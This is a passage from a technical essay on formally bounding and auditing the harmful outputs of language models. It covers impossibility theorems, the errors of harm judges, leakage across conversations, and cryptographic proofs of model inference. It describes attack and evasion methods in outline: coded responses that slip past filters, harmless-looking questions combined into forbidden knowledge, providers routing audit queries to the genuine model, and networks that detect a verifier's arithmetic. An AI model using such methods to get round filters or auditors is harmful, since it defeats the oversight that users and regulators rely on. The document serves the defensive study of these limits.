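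Some of that failure may be due to errors in the network, which was 95% accurate on a grid of test points. If any of those errors lay inside the region, the claim was false there and the method correctly withheld a certificate. The experiment provides little evidence about better methods, which track how numbers depend on each other and split the input region into smaller parts. These methods give tighter results, but exact verification can take exponential time, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about 60 million times as many parameters as Agarwal's network. Emde and colleagues note that research on certificates for text models has mostly dealt with classifiers, which give one label, rather than models that generate text. A proof about generated text has to repeat the whole analysis for each token and allow for everything the model might have written before it.

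### Whether some input can produce any output

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. If a network is surjective, no proof can show that every input avoids harmful outputs, and better bounding methods would not help. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves something close to surjectivity for neural network architectures.

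Their main proof uses a common design called pre-layer normalisation. Each part of the network rescales its input x to a limited size, applies some function f to it, and adds the original x back:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where LN is the rescaling step. Because LN(x) has a limited size and f is continuous, f(LN(x)) can never exceed some fixed size. To obtain a desired output y, one needs an input with

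x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side always stays within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input. A chain of surjective parts is also surjective, so a GPT-style transformer is surjective almost regardless of its training.

However, the inputs in this theorem are continuous vectors, and only 128,256 isolated points among them are the vectors of real tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab state that the theorem assumes direct control over these vectors, which users normally lack, and does not directly apply to attacks with ordinary prompts. The theorem also treats one pass through the network as the whole output, whereas a model generating text feeds each output back in as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab also prove in an appendix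 that a two-step version of this loop is never surjective, even with continuous vectors, because the second output must stay within a fixed distance of the first.

Counting leads to a similar conclusion for real tokens. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one response, so prompts of up to 1,000 tokens can produce only about 10⁵¹⁰⁸ different responses. There are about 10¹⁰²¹⁶ possible responses of 2,000 tokens, so nearly all of them are unreachable. But nearly all of the unreachable responses are gibberish, and every harmful response could still be reachable.

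The theorem does weaken evidence based on arbitrary input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to find input vectors for GPT-2 that made its last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published years after the model was trained. Someone who saw only the output might have concluded that the model had memorised the article. A witness therefore needs to be a real prompt, or at least an input that a user of the deployed system could supply.

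Two studies with real prompts reach different results. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that a few well-chosen tokens could often turn even the least likely next token into the most likely one. *GenCtrl* (2026) finds that current models are seldom controllable on simple tasks. But *GenCtrl* uses a stricter criterion. It counts a model as controllable only if a user can reach every output in a set from every starting point, whereas an attacker needs just one harmful output from one starting point. The searches in *What's the Magic Word?* can prove that some prompt produces an output, but not that no prompt does. *GenCtrl*'s limits on the reachable outputs hold with a stated confidence, like those from sampling.

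### The impossibility theorems

Agarwal draws a much broader conclusion, that nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited set of inputs. Specifically, Agarwal claims that no procedure for classifying AI systems as aligned or misaligned can be sound, complete and tractable. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete procedure never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable procedure has a running time that grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

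The first of two theorems is that no sound and complete procedure is tractable. For simple feedforward networks, it relies on an earlier proof that verification is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For systems that can carry out any computation, it relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

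The second part doesn't apply to bounded inputs. Agarwal concedes that a deployed language model with a fixed context window and finite precision is not a universal computer, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply and only the hardness result remains. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows in more detail that once inputs have a maximum length, it is decidable whether any of them makes a transformer give a certain answer, although the problem stays hard. In principle, someone could run all 10⁵¹⁰⁸ prompts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) has a comparable result for a fixed finite system, whose safety is decidable but intractable in the worst case.

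*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves the strongest hardness result for transformers. The problem is to decide whether a simplified transformer, which accepts or rejects each text, accepts any text at all. This is like asking whether any prompt leads to a certain output. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the problem in less than doubly exponential time, because a small transformer can count to enormous numbers and the shortest text it accepts may be doubly exponentially long. Texts that long do not fit in a context window, so the proof as it stands does not carry over to deployed models.

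These results all concern the worst case over a family of systems. They show that no procedure is fast for every network, but they leave open whether a proof exists for a particular one. Programmers routinely prove facts about individual programs despite Rice's theorem, and the two-line proof about constrained decoding works for any network. Hardness doesn't protect a model from attack either, because, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, attackers need to succeed only in some cases. The many known jailbreaks suggest that harmful prompts are rarely difficult to find.

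Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A procedure that runs in limited time can try only finitely many inputs. An aligned and a misaligned system could behave identically on all of them, so the procedure must treat both alike, and a sound procedure must reject both.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it assumes that the procedure learns about a system only by trying inputs, even though Agarwal's definitions give it the whole system, including the parameters. The theorem is illustrated with a classifier that outputs 1 if a number is above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of test inputs can separate all the aligned classifiers from the misaligned ones, but someone who can read θ only has to check whether it is at most 0.05. Similarly, in the experiment with interval bound propagation,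 a single calculation certified a region with infinitely many inputs. So the second theorem applies to an auditor who can only send prompts to a service, and its proof does not cover one who has the weights.

Incompleteness also does not prevent certificates from being correct. A verifier can reject some safe systems and still be right about every system it accepts, and developers can build systems that are easy to verify, as Emde and colleagues did. Agarwal accepts that any two of the three properties are achievable together, a more modest position than the paper's title suggests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the preprint in arguing that alignment is unsolvable, but grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Limiting a precisely defined set of outputs is one such narrow problem.

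### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how much such narrow guarantees can achieve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, proposes building AI systems around proofs from the start. The framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern a probability instead of a certainty. Emde and colleagues cite Bengio's call for upper bounds on harmful behaviour as a reason for their work.

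A verifier can check each output that a network proposes and block those without a proof, so the difficulty of analysing transformers is a weaker objection to this programme than it first appears. VALID similarly checks each response without analysing the large model. For example, if a model writes a program and a proof that the program never accesses the wrong memory, a small, trusted checker can confirm the proof, whatever prompt the model received.

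In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only to the extent that the model of the world is accurate. He doubts that anyone can model biology or human behaviour well enough for strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic is also sceptical that formal proofs can make AI as safe as their supporters hope.

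This objection is stronger the more a claim about outputs depends on facts outside the text. Proving that no response contains an address from a given list requires no model of the world, and constrained decoding makes that proof possible for every prompt. But a proof that no response helps anyone build a weapon would need a model of what readers already know, what they can buy and what they might combine with other sources. Dickson's objection seems right for claims like the second, and the proof methods in this area don't resolve it. These methods are most promising for outputs such as code and database queries, where another program can check the property that matters.

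## How the definition of harm limits the guarantee

A proven bound on a model's harm probability is a bound on how often an oracle labels its responses harmful. It applies to harm itself only to the extent that the labels are correct. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that harmfulness has no complete formal definition and that no program can decide for all code whether it is secure, so every evaluation has to use a procedure that a computer can carry out. They correctly add that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles, so errors in the oracles would make them just as unreliable. But a bound of one in a million implies far more precision than a benchmark score, and an oracle that errs once in a hundred responses isn't accurate enough to support it.

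### What each kind of oracle can specify

| Oracle | What it can specify | Same label every time? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String list | Exact words, names or addresses | Yes | Misses rewordings, flags refusals that mention a listed word |
| Static analyser | Known patterns in code | Yes | Misses flaws that no rule describes, flags code that is safe in context |
| Toxicity classifier | Language that scores above a threshold | Yes, with fixed software | Misses politely worded harm, flags quotations |
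| Model judge | Any standard that fits in written instructions | Only with a fixed model and deterministic decoding | Vary with the judge and the subject |
| Human reviewers | Any standard they can learn to apply | No | Disagree with each other |

A list of banned strings can be a crude definition of harm. In the bank robbery experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, the list included "fire" and "gun", so a refusal that warned about guns would count as harmful. In their explosives experiment, one flagged response listed the explosive, under another name, as its own first ingredient. Kapoor and colleagues describe work by Cai and colleagues (2026) that separates three questions combined in a single harmful-or-harmless label: whether the response broke a rule, whether it had enough substance to be useful, and whether its content was accurate. A string list does not directly measure any of these.

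Static analysers are more precise but cover a narrower subject. Wadhwa and colleagues checked for insecure code with an analyser that combines 26 text patterns with 38 syntax queries. Such tools still make many errors, as the false reports from Pulse-X showed.

A model judge can apply a standard that nobody knows how to write as a program, but the standard changes if the model does. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their figures depend on the exact versions of their judges and may change if a provider updates or withdraws one. An evaluator who wants others to check a bound therefore has to preserve both the judge and its instructions.

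Random labels are easier to handle in sampling than in a search. If each response gets a fresh, independent label, the Clopper-Pearson interval still covers the probability that a random response receives a harmful label. A search adds up probabilities under fixed labels, so it has to give each response a single label and keep it.

### How often judges and people disagree

Studies of judges often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

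κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed share of agreement and c is the share that chance alone would produce. The correction matters when harm is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses, but kappa was only 0.67. Each judge flagged about 21 responses, so two judges that flagged that many at random would already agree on about 85%. Both judges flagged roughly 15 of the same responses, and in 12 cases only one of them raised a flag. The main judge agreed better with a human annotator (κ = 0.86 on 185 responses), though a single annotator can't show how much people differ.

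People differ in how they label responses. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.84 among three trained annotators, and a majority vote of five model judges matched the annotators' majority on 92.2% of 500 responses. The judges disagreed most on the label "harmful", splitting three to two on 11.6% of responses. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but the sample was only 80. Agreement was much lower in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), where model judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% on self-harm. That study notes that agreement is higher in other work where judges score safety on an absolute scale, so its figures may partly reflect a harder task.

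To tell which bound may be wrong, an evaluator needs to know both how many flagged responses are harmless and how many responses labelled safe are harmful. An overall agreement rate doesn't separate the two. Four studies give enough detail to work out both figures. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had people check 100 responses that its judge flagged and 100 that it labelled safe. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge's labels with people's on 500 responses from models that accept audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) did so on 270 responses. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test on 1,435 responses to harmless prompts.

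| Study | Flagged, but harmless according to people | Labelled safe, but harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 1 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 226 (19%) | 3 of 274 (1%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 179 (6%) | 26 of about 91 (29%) |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, harmless prompts | about 326 of 352 (93%) | about 19 of 1,083 (2%) |

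The shares depend on how common harm is in each sample, so they don't carry over to another model. On harmless prompts, where people found only 45 harmful responses, nearly every flag was a false alarm. The judges flagged harmless answers for sensitive vocabulary and missed about two fifths of the real harm because it was framed as information. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest alternatives.

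*SARSteer* calls its measured harm rates upper bounds because its judge's errors were mostly false alarms. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its own rates lower bounds because its judge's errors were mostly missed harm. Neither bound is sound, since the first judge also missed three harmful responses and the second also raised ten false alarms. The errors show only whether each measured rate is likely to be too high or too low.

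### When a harmful beginning stays harmful

A search that counts a whole branch as harmful once its beginning is harmful relies on the closure assumption that the oracle also labels every continuation harmful. Nazeri and colleagues take this idea from formal methods, where no later event can restore a safety property once it has been violated. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle has violated the requirement to avoid collisions, whatever it does next.

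Closure holds for a leaked email address, because no later sentence can remove the address from the response. The software still has to check where the address ends, because adding one letter to "ann@firm.co" turns it into "ann@firm.com", which may not be on the list.

The assumption that every continuation of a harmful opening is also harmful can be wrong, because the model may quote something hateful and then rebut it. Suppose a history student asks about wartime propaganda, and with probability 0.04 the response opens with a hateful slogan. The model then explains why the slogan is false nine times out of ten and endorses it otherwise. An oracle that classifies complete responses would find a harm probability of 0.004 on this branch. A search that stopped at the slogan would add 0.04 to its lower bound, ten times the correct amount.

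The same mistake leaves an upper bound valid but higher than it needs to be, because the search never adds the slogan's branch to the safe total. Stopping at a refusal and counting the whole branch as safe could make the upper bound invalid, because harm may still follow, as it does after "but" in the toy model.

An evaluator can also make closure true by definition. Wadhwa and colleagues do this for toxicity by counting a whole response as harmful if any beginning of it is toxic. The bound is then sound, but it applies to a different property, which counts the slogan as harmful even when the response goes on to rebut it. For insecure code, they assume that once a rule matches, later text never undoes the match. This is plausible for most rules, but a syntax query could match an unfinished line and stop matching when the line is complete.

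The stricter definition makes more sense for some harms than for others. A chat service usually displays text as the model generates it, so a user reads a dangerous instruction before a retraction appears. The student who reads the slogan suffers no comparable harm.

### False alarms and missed harms

Oracle errors affect the two bounds differently. Suppose a search has explored a prompt's entire generation tree, and the oracle flags responses with a total probability of 0.05 as harmful and labels the rest safe. The search then gives a harm probability of exactly 0.05.

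Reviewers then read the flagged responses and confirm harm in those that make up 0.03 of the probability, while the remaining 0.02 consists of false alarms. The original lower bound was too high, but 0.03 is a sound replacement under the reviewers' standard, whatever the oracle's error rate. If the reviewers have time for only some of the witnesses, the total probability of those they confirm is still a sound lower bound. If a witness is only the beginning of a response, they must also judge whether every continuation would be harmful.

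The harms that the oracle misses are among the responses it labels safe, which an evaluator has no reason to read. If 1% of the safe-labelled probability is really harmful, it adds 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 to the 0.03 found by reviewing the flagged responses, and the true harm probability is 0.0395. An evaluator who reported 0.03 as an upper bound would be wrong. The oracle's own figure of 0.05 is high enough, but only because the false alarms outweigh the misses. If more than about 2.1% of the safe-labelled probability were harmful, 0.05 would be too low as well.

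When the same oracle also serves as a filter, the harm probability under the oracle is zero, but users still receive harmful responses with probability 0.0095.

To repair the upper bound, people have to read responses that the oracle labelled safe. They can sample these in proportion to their probability by drawing responses from the model and discarding the flagged ones. This weighting is essential because one missed response with probability 0.005 adds more to the probability of harm than a thousand with probability 10⁻⁹ each. If 300 sampled responses contain no harm, the miss rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, and the corrected upper bound is about 0.04. If three of the 300 are harmful, which is the average number for a true miss rate of 1%, the limit on the miss rate is about 2.6% and the upper bound rises to 0.054.

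The result is a confidence bound, even if the search was exact. Establishing a limit of one in a million would again take 3 million sampled responses, and people would now have to read them.

Disagreement among reviewers leaves some uncertainty that more reading cannot remove. For the lower bound, a cautious evaluator could count only the responses that all reviewers call harmful, and for the upper bound, every response that at least one reviewer calls harmful. The gap between the bounds would then include the responses on which reviewers disagree.

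### Harm that no single response contains

An oracle that labels one response at a time can label each one correctly and still miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, a company's chatbot might refuse to reveal anyone's salary but give the average for any group. A user who asks for the average for ten employees and the average for nine of them can calculate the tenth employee's salary, even though neither answer contains it.

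*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a general objection to judging outputs by their meaning. A user can ask in separate conversations for parts that each have an ordinary purpose, then combine them into something the model would have refused to provide. A filter that checks one conversation has no access to the others or to the user's plan. The argument is weaker when making the plan is the difficult part. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a model doesn't help a user by supplying the letters of the alphabet, because the user would already need to know the forbidden text to arrange them.

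Their other objection is that a text's meaning depends on who reads it. Suppose a filter forbids some texts because of their meaning and permits others. For any forbidden text, some reversible code turns it into a permitted one, and a reader who knows the code can recover the original. If the filter has to treat a text and its coded version alike, and any user might know any code, it must forbid everything or permit everything.

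The proof assumes a model that can apply any code it is given, though Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes. It also covers only filters that read the output alone. A filter that also reads the request may notice the instruction to use a code. The theorem therefore doesn't show that most ordinary text is suspect. But even the possibility of a harmful response written in code is a problem for a formal guarantee, because an oracle that cannot read the code would label the response safe, and the upper bound would then be too low.

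Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what a reader learns instead of labelling responses. If p is the reader's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the conversations and p′ is the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p).

Suppose a set of harmless answers raises a reader's confidence to 0.95. Using natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.27 for a novice who began by guessing among four options and 0.05 for an expert who began at 0.90. The same text therefore leaks about 25 times as much to the novice, and no label on the text alone can express this difference.

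Glukhov and colleagues ran tests with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, using small models in place of the reader. Combining answers to innocent-looking questions leaked more information on average than a standard jailbreak, a statistically significant difference in three of four comparisons. Multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for practical ability, so the result is better evidence for the argument about measurement than for any estimate of real danger. They also prove that a system can guarantee low leakage only by withholding some information that honest users want, because honest and malicious users ask for the same facts.

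### Properties that a program can check

Narrow guarantees can still be useful. The 2023 paper concedes that software can check whether a text contains a given pattern, and that a developer can restrict a model to a set of pre-approved outputs. For example, a guarantee that no response contains an address from a fixed list helps if those are the addresses the developer has to protect. Restating that guarantee as a claim that the model never leaks private information would be misleading.

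When the output goes to another program, such as a database, a secret code between the model and a user makes no difference. But a tool may still carry out several permitted commands that together cause damage. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because a list of 50 approved commands allows more than 300 million sequences of five.

Some properties avoid this problem because they still hold when outputs are combined. If no single database query can delete a record, no sequence of queries can. Secrecy lacks this property, as the two salary averages show, so a guarantee about secrets has to cover everything a user can ask for, taken together.

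## Auditing a claim about a deployed model

A developer can compute a correct bound for one system and serve its users a different one. The cause may be a new filter, a hidden change that saves money, or a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug that Anthropic disclosed. For weeks, the bug stopped Anthropic's service from picking the most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters. A bound that assumed the intended decoding rule would not have applied during those weeks.

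An outsider therefore needs evidence about the deployed system, which includes the system prompt, decoding rule, filters, tools and serving software as well as the model.

| Part of the claim | What the auditor checks | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The service runs the same file that the developer analysed | A cheaper or retrained model |
| Decoding rule | Temperature, truncation and length limit in the running software | Top-k sampling where the bound assumes top-p |
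| System prompt, filters and tools | Their exact text, versions and settings | A hidden instruction that changes every probability |
| Prompts and harm oracle | Both parties fixed them before seeing any results | A report that includes only the favourable tests |
| Computation | The probabilities, labels and sums | Probability that the software counted twice |

Cryptographic hashes help with most of these checks. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of a prompt list before the test, nobody can read the prompts from it, but anyone can later confirm that the list stayed the same. The developer should publish the hash of the model's weights before it sees the prompts, because otherwise it could train the model on them and submit the result.

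### Checking that a model can produce harm

To check a witness, an auditor labels the response with the harm oracle and recomputes the response's probability in a single pass through the model, as Hayes and colleagues did for memorised texts. If the claim adds up the probabilities of several witnesses, the auditor also checks that they are all different and that none is the beginning of another.

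A witness is valid no matter how it was found, so the auditor doesn't need to trust the search software, and nobody has to choose the test in advance. Replaying the response is also usually faster than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes existing text three to five times faster than it writes new text, because it can handle all positions at once.

Without access to token probabilities, an auditor can only send the prompt repeatedly and check whether the harmful response appears. The toy witness "Comply, harm" has a probability of 0.030, so an auditor would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The earlier 200-token response has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the same chance would require more than four billion attempts.

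### Checking that harm is impossible or rare

To verify an upper bound, the auditor has to check everything that contributes to the safe total, because a single harmful response wrongly labeled safe can make the bound too low. BEAVER used an average of 1,134 forward passes per code prompt on Qwen3-4B, compared with one for a witness.

Repeating the search is still realistic when the weights are public and the responses are short, as in BEAVER's tests. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a model card, the document developers publish with a model, could state the certified share of risky prompts. Anyone who adopts the model could then recompute the figure for their own users' prompts.

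An auditor could also check random parts of the search. Suppose the developer commits to a list of harmless responses with a claimed total probability of S. The auditor draws m of them, in proportion to their claimed probabilities, and recomputes each probability and label. If a share f of the claimed total is false, all m checks miss the problem with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. When every check succeeds, f is therefore at most about 3/m with 95% confidence, and

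H(x) ≤ 1 − S × (1 − 3/m).

Suppose a developer wrongly labels the toy path through "but" as harmless and claims a safe total of 0.970. A hundred random checks would catch the error about 86% of the time.

This method cannot establish very low limits with few checks. The formula never gives a value below 3/m, the limit an auditor would get by drawing m responses from the model and finding them all harmless. Random checks are more useful for detecting faults that affect the whole search, such as the wrong weights or temperature, because checking almost any path reveals them.

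*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checking to the calculations inside a model. The provider records these in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets it reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the original record. The provider then reveals the entries along randomly chosen paths. On an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds. As with a list of responses, a provider that altered only a few entries could pass by luck.

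Some proofs that cover every prompt are very easy to recheck, such as the proof that constrained decoding never produces a forbidden string. The auditor still has to establish that the service applies the constraint to every request and that no older version of the interface bypasses it.

### When a true claim fails after deployment

A few changes to the toy system are enough to make correct claims about the model false for the service.

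| Deployed system, at temperature 1 | Harm probability of x1 |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.049 |
| A filter replaces "Comply, harm" with a refusal | 0.019 |
| A filter discards "Comply, harm" and the software draws again | 0.0196 |
| A system prompt doubles the probability of Comply to 0.10 | 0.078 |

The first filter blocks the best witness, so the claim that harm has a probability of at least 0.030 no longer holds. Harm is still possible through "but". If the software draws another response instead of refusing, that path becomes slightly more probable, because the remaining responses share the discarded one's probability. The system prompt instead invalidates the claim that the harm probability is below 5%.

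Tools add new branches to the generation tree. When a chat model searches the web, the results enter its context, and it continues from text that the developer did not analyse and that an attacker may have written. Suppose the toy system runs a search for one request in ten and nobody has examined what follows. The upper bound must allow for harm in all of those cases, so it rises from 0.049 to 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 = 0.144. Earlier messages in a conversation cause the same problem, since x1 after a long discussion is a different prompt from x1 alone. A higher length limit also adds unexamined branches.

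Once a model's weights are updated, numerical bounds computed for the old weights no longer apply. Even a little extra training can change every probability in the tree, and the old calculation can't be used to work out by how much. Guarantees that depend on the surrounding software, such as constrained decoding, hold for as long as that software stays in place.

### Getting different results from the same model

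An auditor who has the right weights and settings may still compute probabilities that differ from the service's. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server can therefore be repeatable for a given batch and still give one user different answers to the same request as other traffic changes.

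Greedy decoding doesn't prevent a model from giving different responses to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B on one prompt gave 80 different responses. Batch effects may also explain some of the verdict changes that *The Instability of Safety* found at temperature 0.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the problem under greedy decoding on four models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Small differences remained on other tasks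 and models, so the 32-bit format reduces the problem but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

In one example, two runs produced the same text until the next word, which was "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" and the rest of the response diverged.

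Shifts like these affect both kinds of claim. If each token of a 200-token witness were 1% less probable on the auditor's machine, the whole witness would be about one-seventh as probable, though errors in random directions would mostly cancel out. A claim of impossibility can fail more abruptly. Under top-p sampling at 0.95, harm is impossible in the toy model only because Refuse has probability exactly 0.95. If rounding lowered that to 0.9499, the rule would also allow Comply, and the probability of harm would rise from 0 to 0.030. An auditor should therefore reject an impossibility claim when any relevant token lies within rounding error of the cut-off.

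Engineers have several ways to make the calculations repeatable:

- Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) puts the reported slowdown at about 20% for matrix multiplication and notes that the results still differ between GPU architectures. Its own system, ReproFuse, uses only operations that different architectures round in the same way.
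- *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the GPU architecture, driver, software image and random seed for each request. Users accept results by default, and others settle a dispute by running the request again.
- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the rounding behaviour of a particular GPU, so that an auditor's rerun can match the original.

Because of rounding, a formal proof can also fail to hold for the deployed model. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a proof about a network with exact arithmetic from one about the network as a computer runs it. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An honest developer is unlikely to train such a network by accident, but an auditor who doesn't trust the developer can't use a proof that ignores rounding to rule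 one out.

### Testing which model a service runs

Auditors often can't reproduce a model's outputs exactly, so many identity tests are statistical. These tests assume that the auditor has a reference copy of the model, which is easy to get for open-weight models but rarely available for others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the suspected fraud, in which a provider advertises one model but answers with a smaller one from the same family, a model from a different family, or a retrained variant.

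*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only text from the service. For each prompt, the auditor obtains one response from the service and typically 100 from the reference copy, then ranks the service's response among them using the reference model's probabilities. If both use the same model and settings, every rank is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks suggest that the provider has substituted a different model. According to the paper, a provider may recognise unusual test queries and send those to the genuine model, so an auditor should use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

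Passing such a test shows only that two distributions look alike on the prompts tested. Karvonen and colleagues get stronger evidence by fixing the randomness. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to the logits and choosing the token with the highest score:

score(v) = u(v) + T × g(v),

where u(v) is the token's logit, T is the temperature and g(v) is the noise that a random seed generates. An auditor who knows the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the service should have chosen. If the service chose another, the gap between the two scores measures the discrepancy. Honest rounding differences usually produce small gaps, whereas a different model or temperature produces many larger ones.

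More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the verifier's. Within 300 output tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version with weights compressed to 4 bits. It had more difficulty distinguishing temperature 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B when honest providers might use different types of GPU. This difficulty matters for a harm bound because changing the temperature alters the probability of every rare response.

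The method is best at finding faults that affect all responses. If a provider used another model for one request in 1,000, an auditor who checked 300 random responses would miss every substitution about 74% of the time. A dishonest provider could also switch models only for requests that an auditor would be unlikely to send.

In another approach, the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each response. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that its fingerprints identified a changed model, prompt or precision every time in its experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found its single threshold too coarse to catch smaller deviations such as compressed weights. They also point out that the fingerprint in all such schemes proves only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could write any text, run the model on it and send a valid fingerprint.

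### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check that a particular model produced a response. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the provider to one set of weights, and then attaches a proof to the response. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced the response.

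Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for language models. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days of preparation. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic released with collaborators at universities and the company StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai developed the other, which *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares in detail with FlashProve.

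| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| What a proof covers | By default, one greedy token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | A whole response, including random sampling, with up to 16,384 tokens of text |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
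| Computation compared with serving | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |

The overheads aren't directly comparable because each team measured against different serving software, but proving has clearly become faster. FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens with the Llama model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

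Sable is more useful for checking a claim about rare harm because its proofs cover sampling. The auditor can supply the random seeds, the provider returns the responses with proofs, and the auditor counts the harmful ones. Solberg estimates a price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. At that price, proving the 3 million harmless responses needed for a limit of one in a million would cost about $190,000, and checking the proofs would take one processor core almost two years. This is expensive for one prompt, but a large company could afford it. FlashProve could not support the same test by default, since it checks a greedy token. A looser option checks every token of a stored response but doesn't verify that the service sampled them at random.

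A developer could also prove the forward passes of a BEAVER search. If Sable's overhead applied, proving a two-minute search would take about an hour and a half, though this is only a rough guess. The auditor would still have to check the oracle's labels.

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses integers, because integer arithmetic gives the same result on every machine. This version sometimes chooses different tokens from the ordinary one. Solberg reports that Sable's integer model chose the same greedy token as the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. For FlashProve, the choices differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets. A harm bound for the ordinary model therefore doesn't apply to the integer version. The developer would have to compute the bound for the integer version and serve that version to users.

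The software also has to implement the proven protocol correctly. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree. According to Solberg, about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a company's secret weights, so the present version suits open-weight models.

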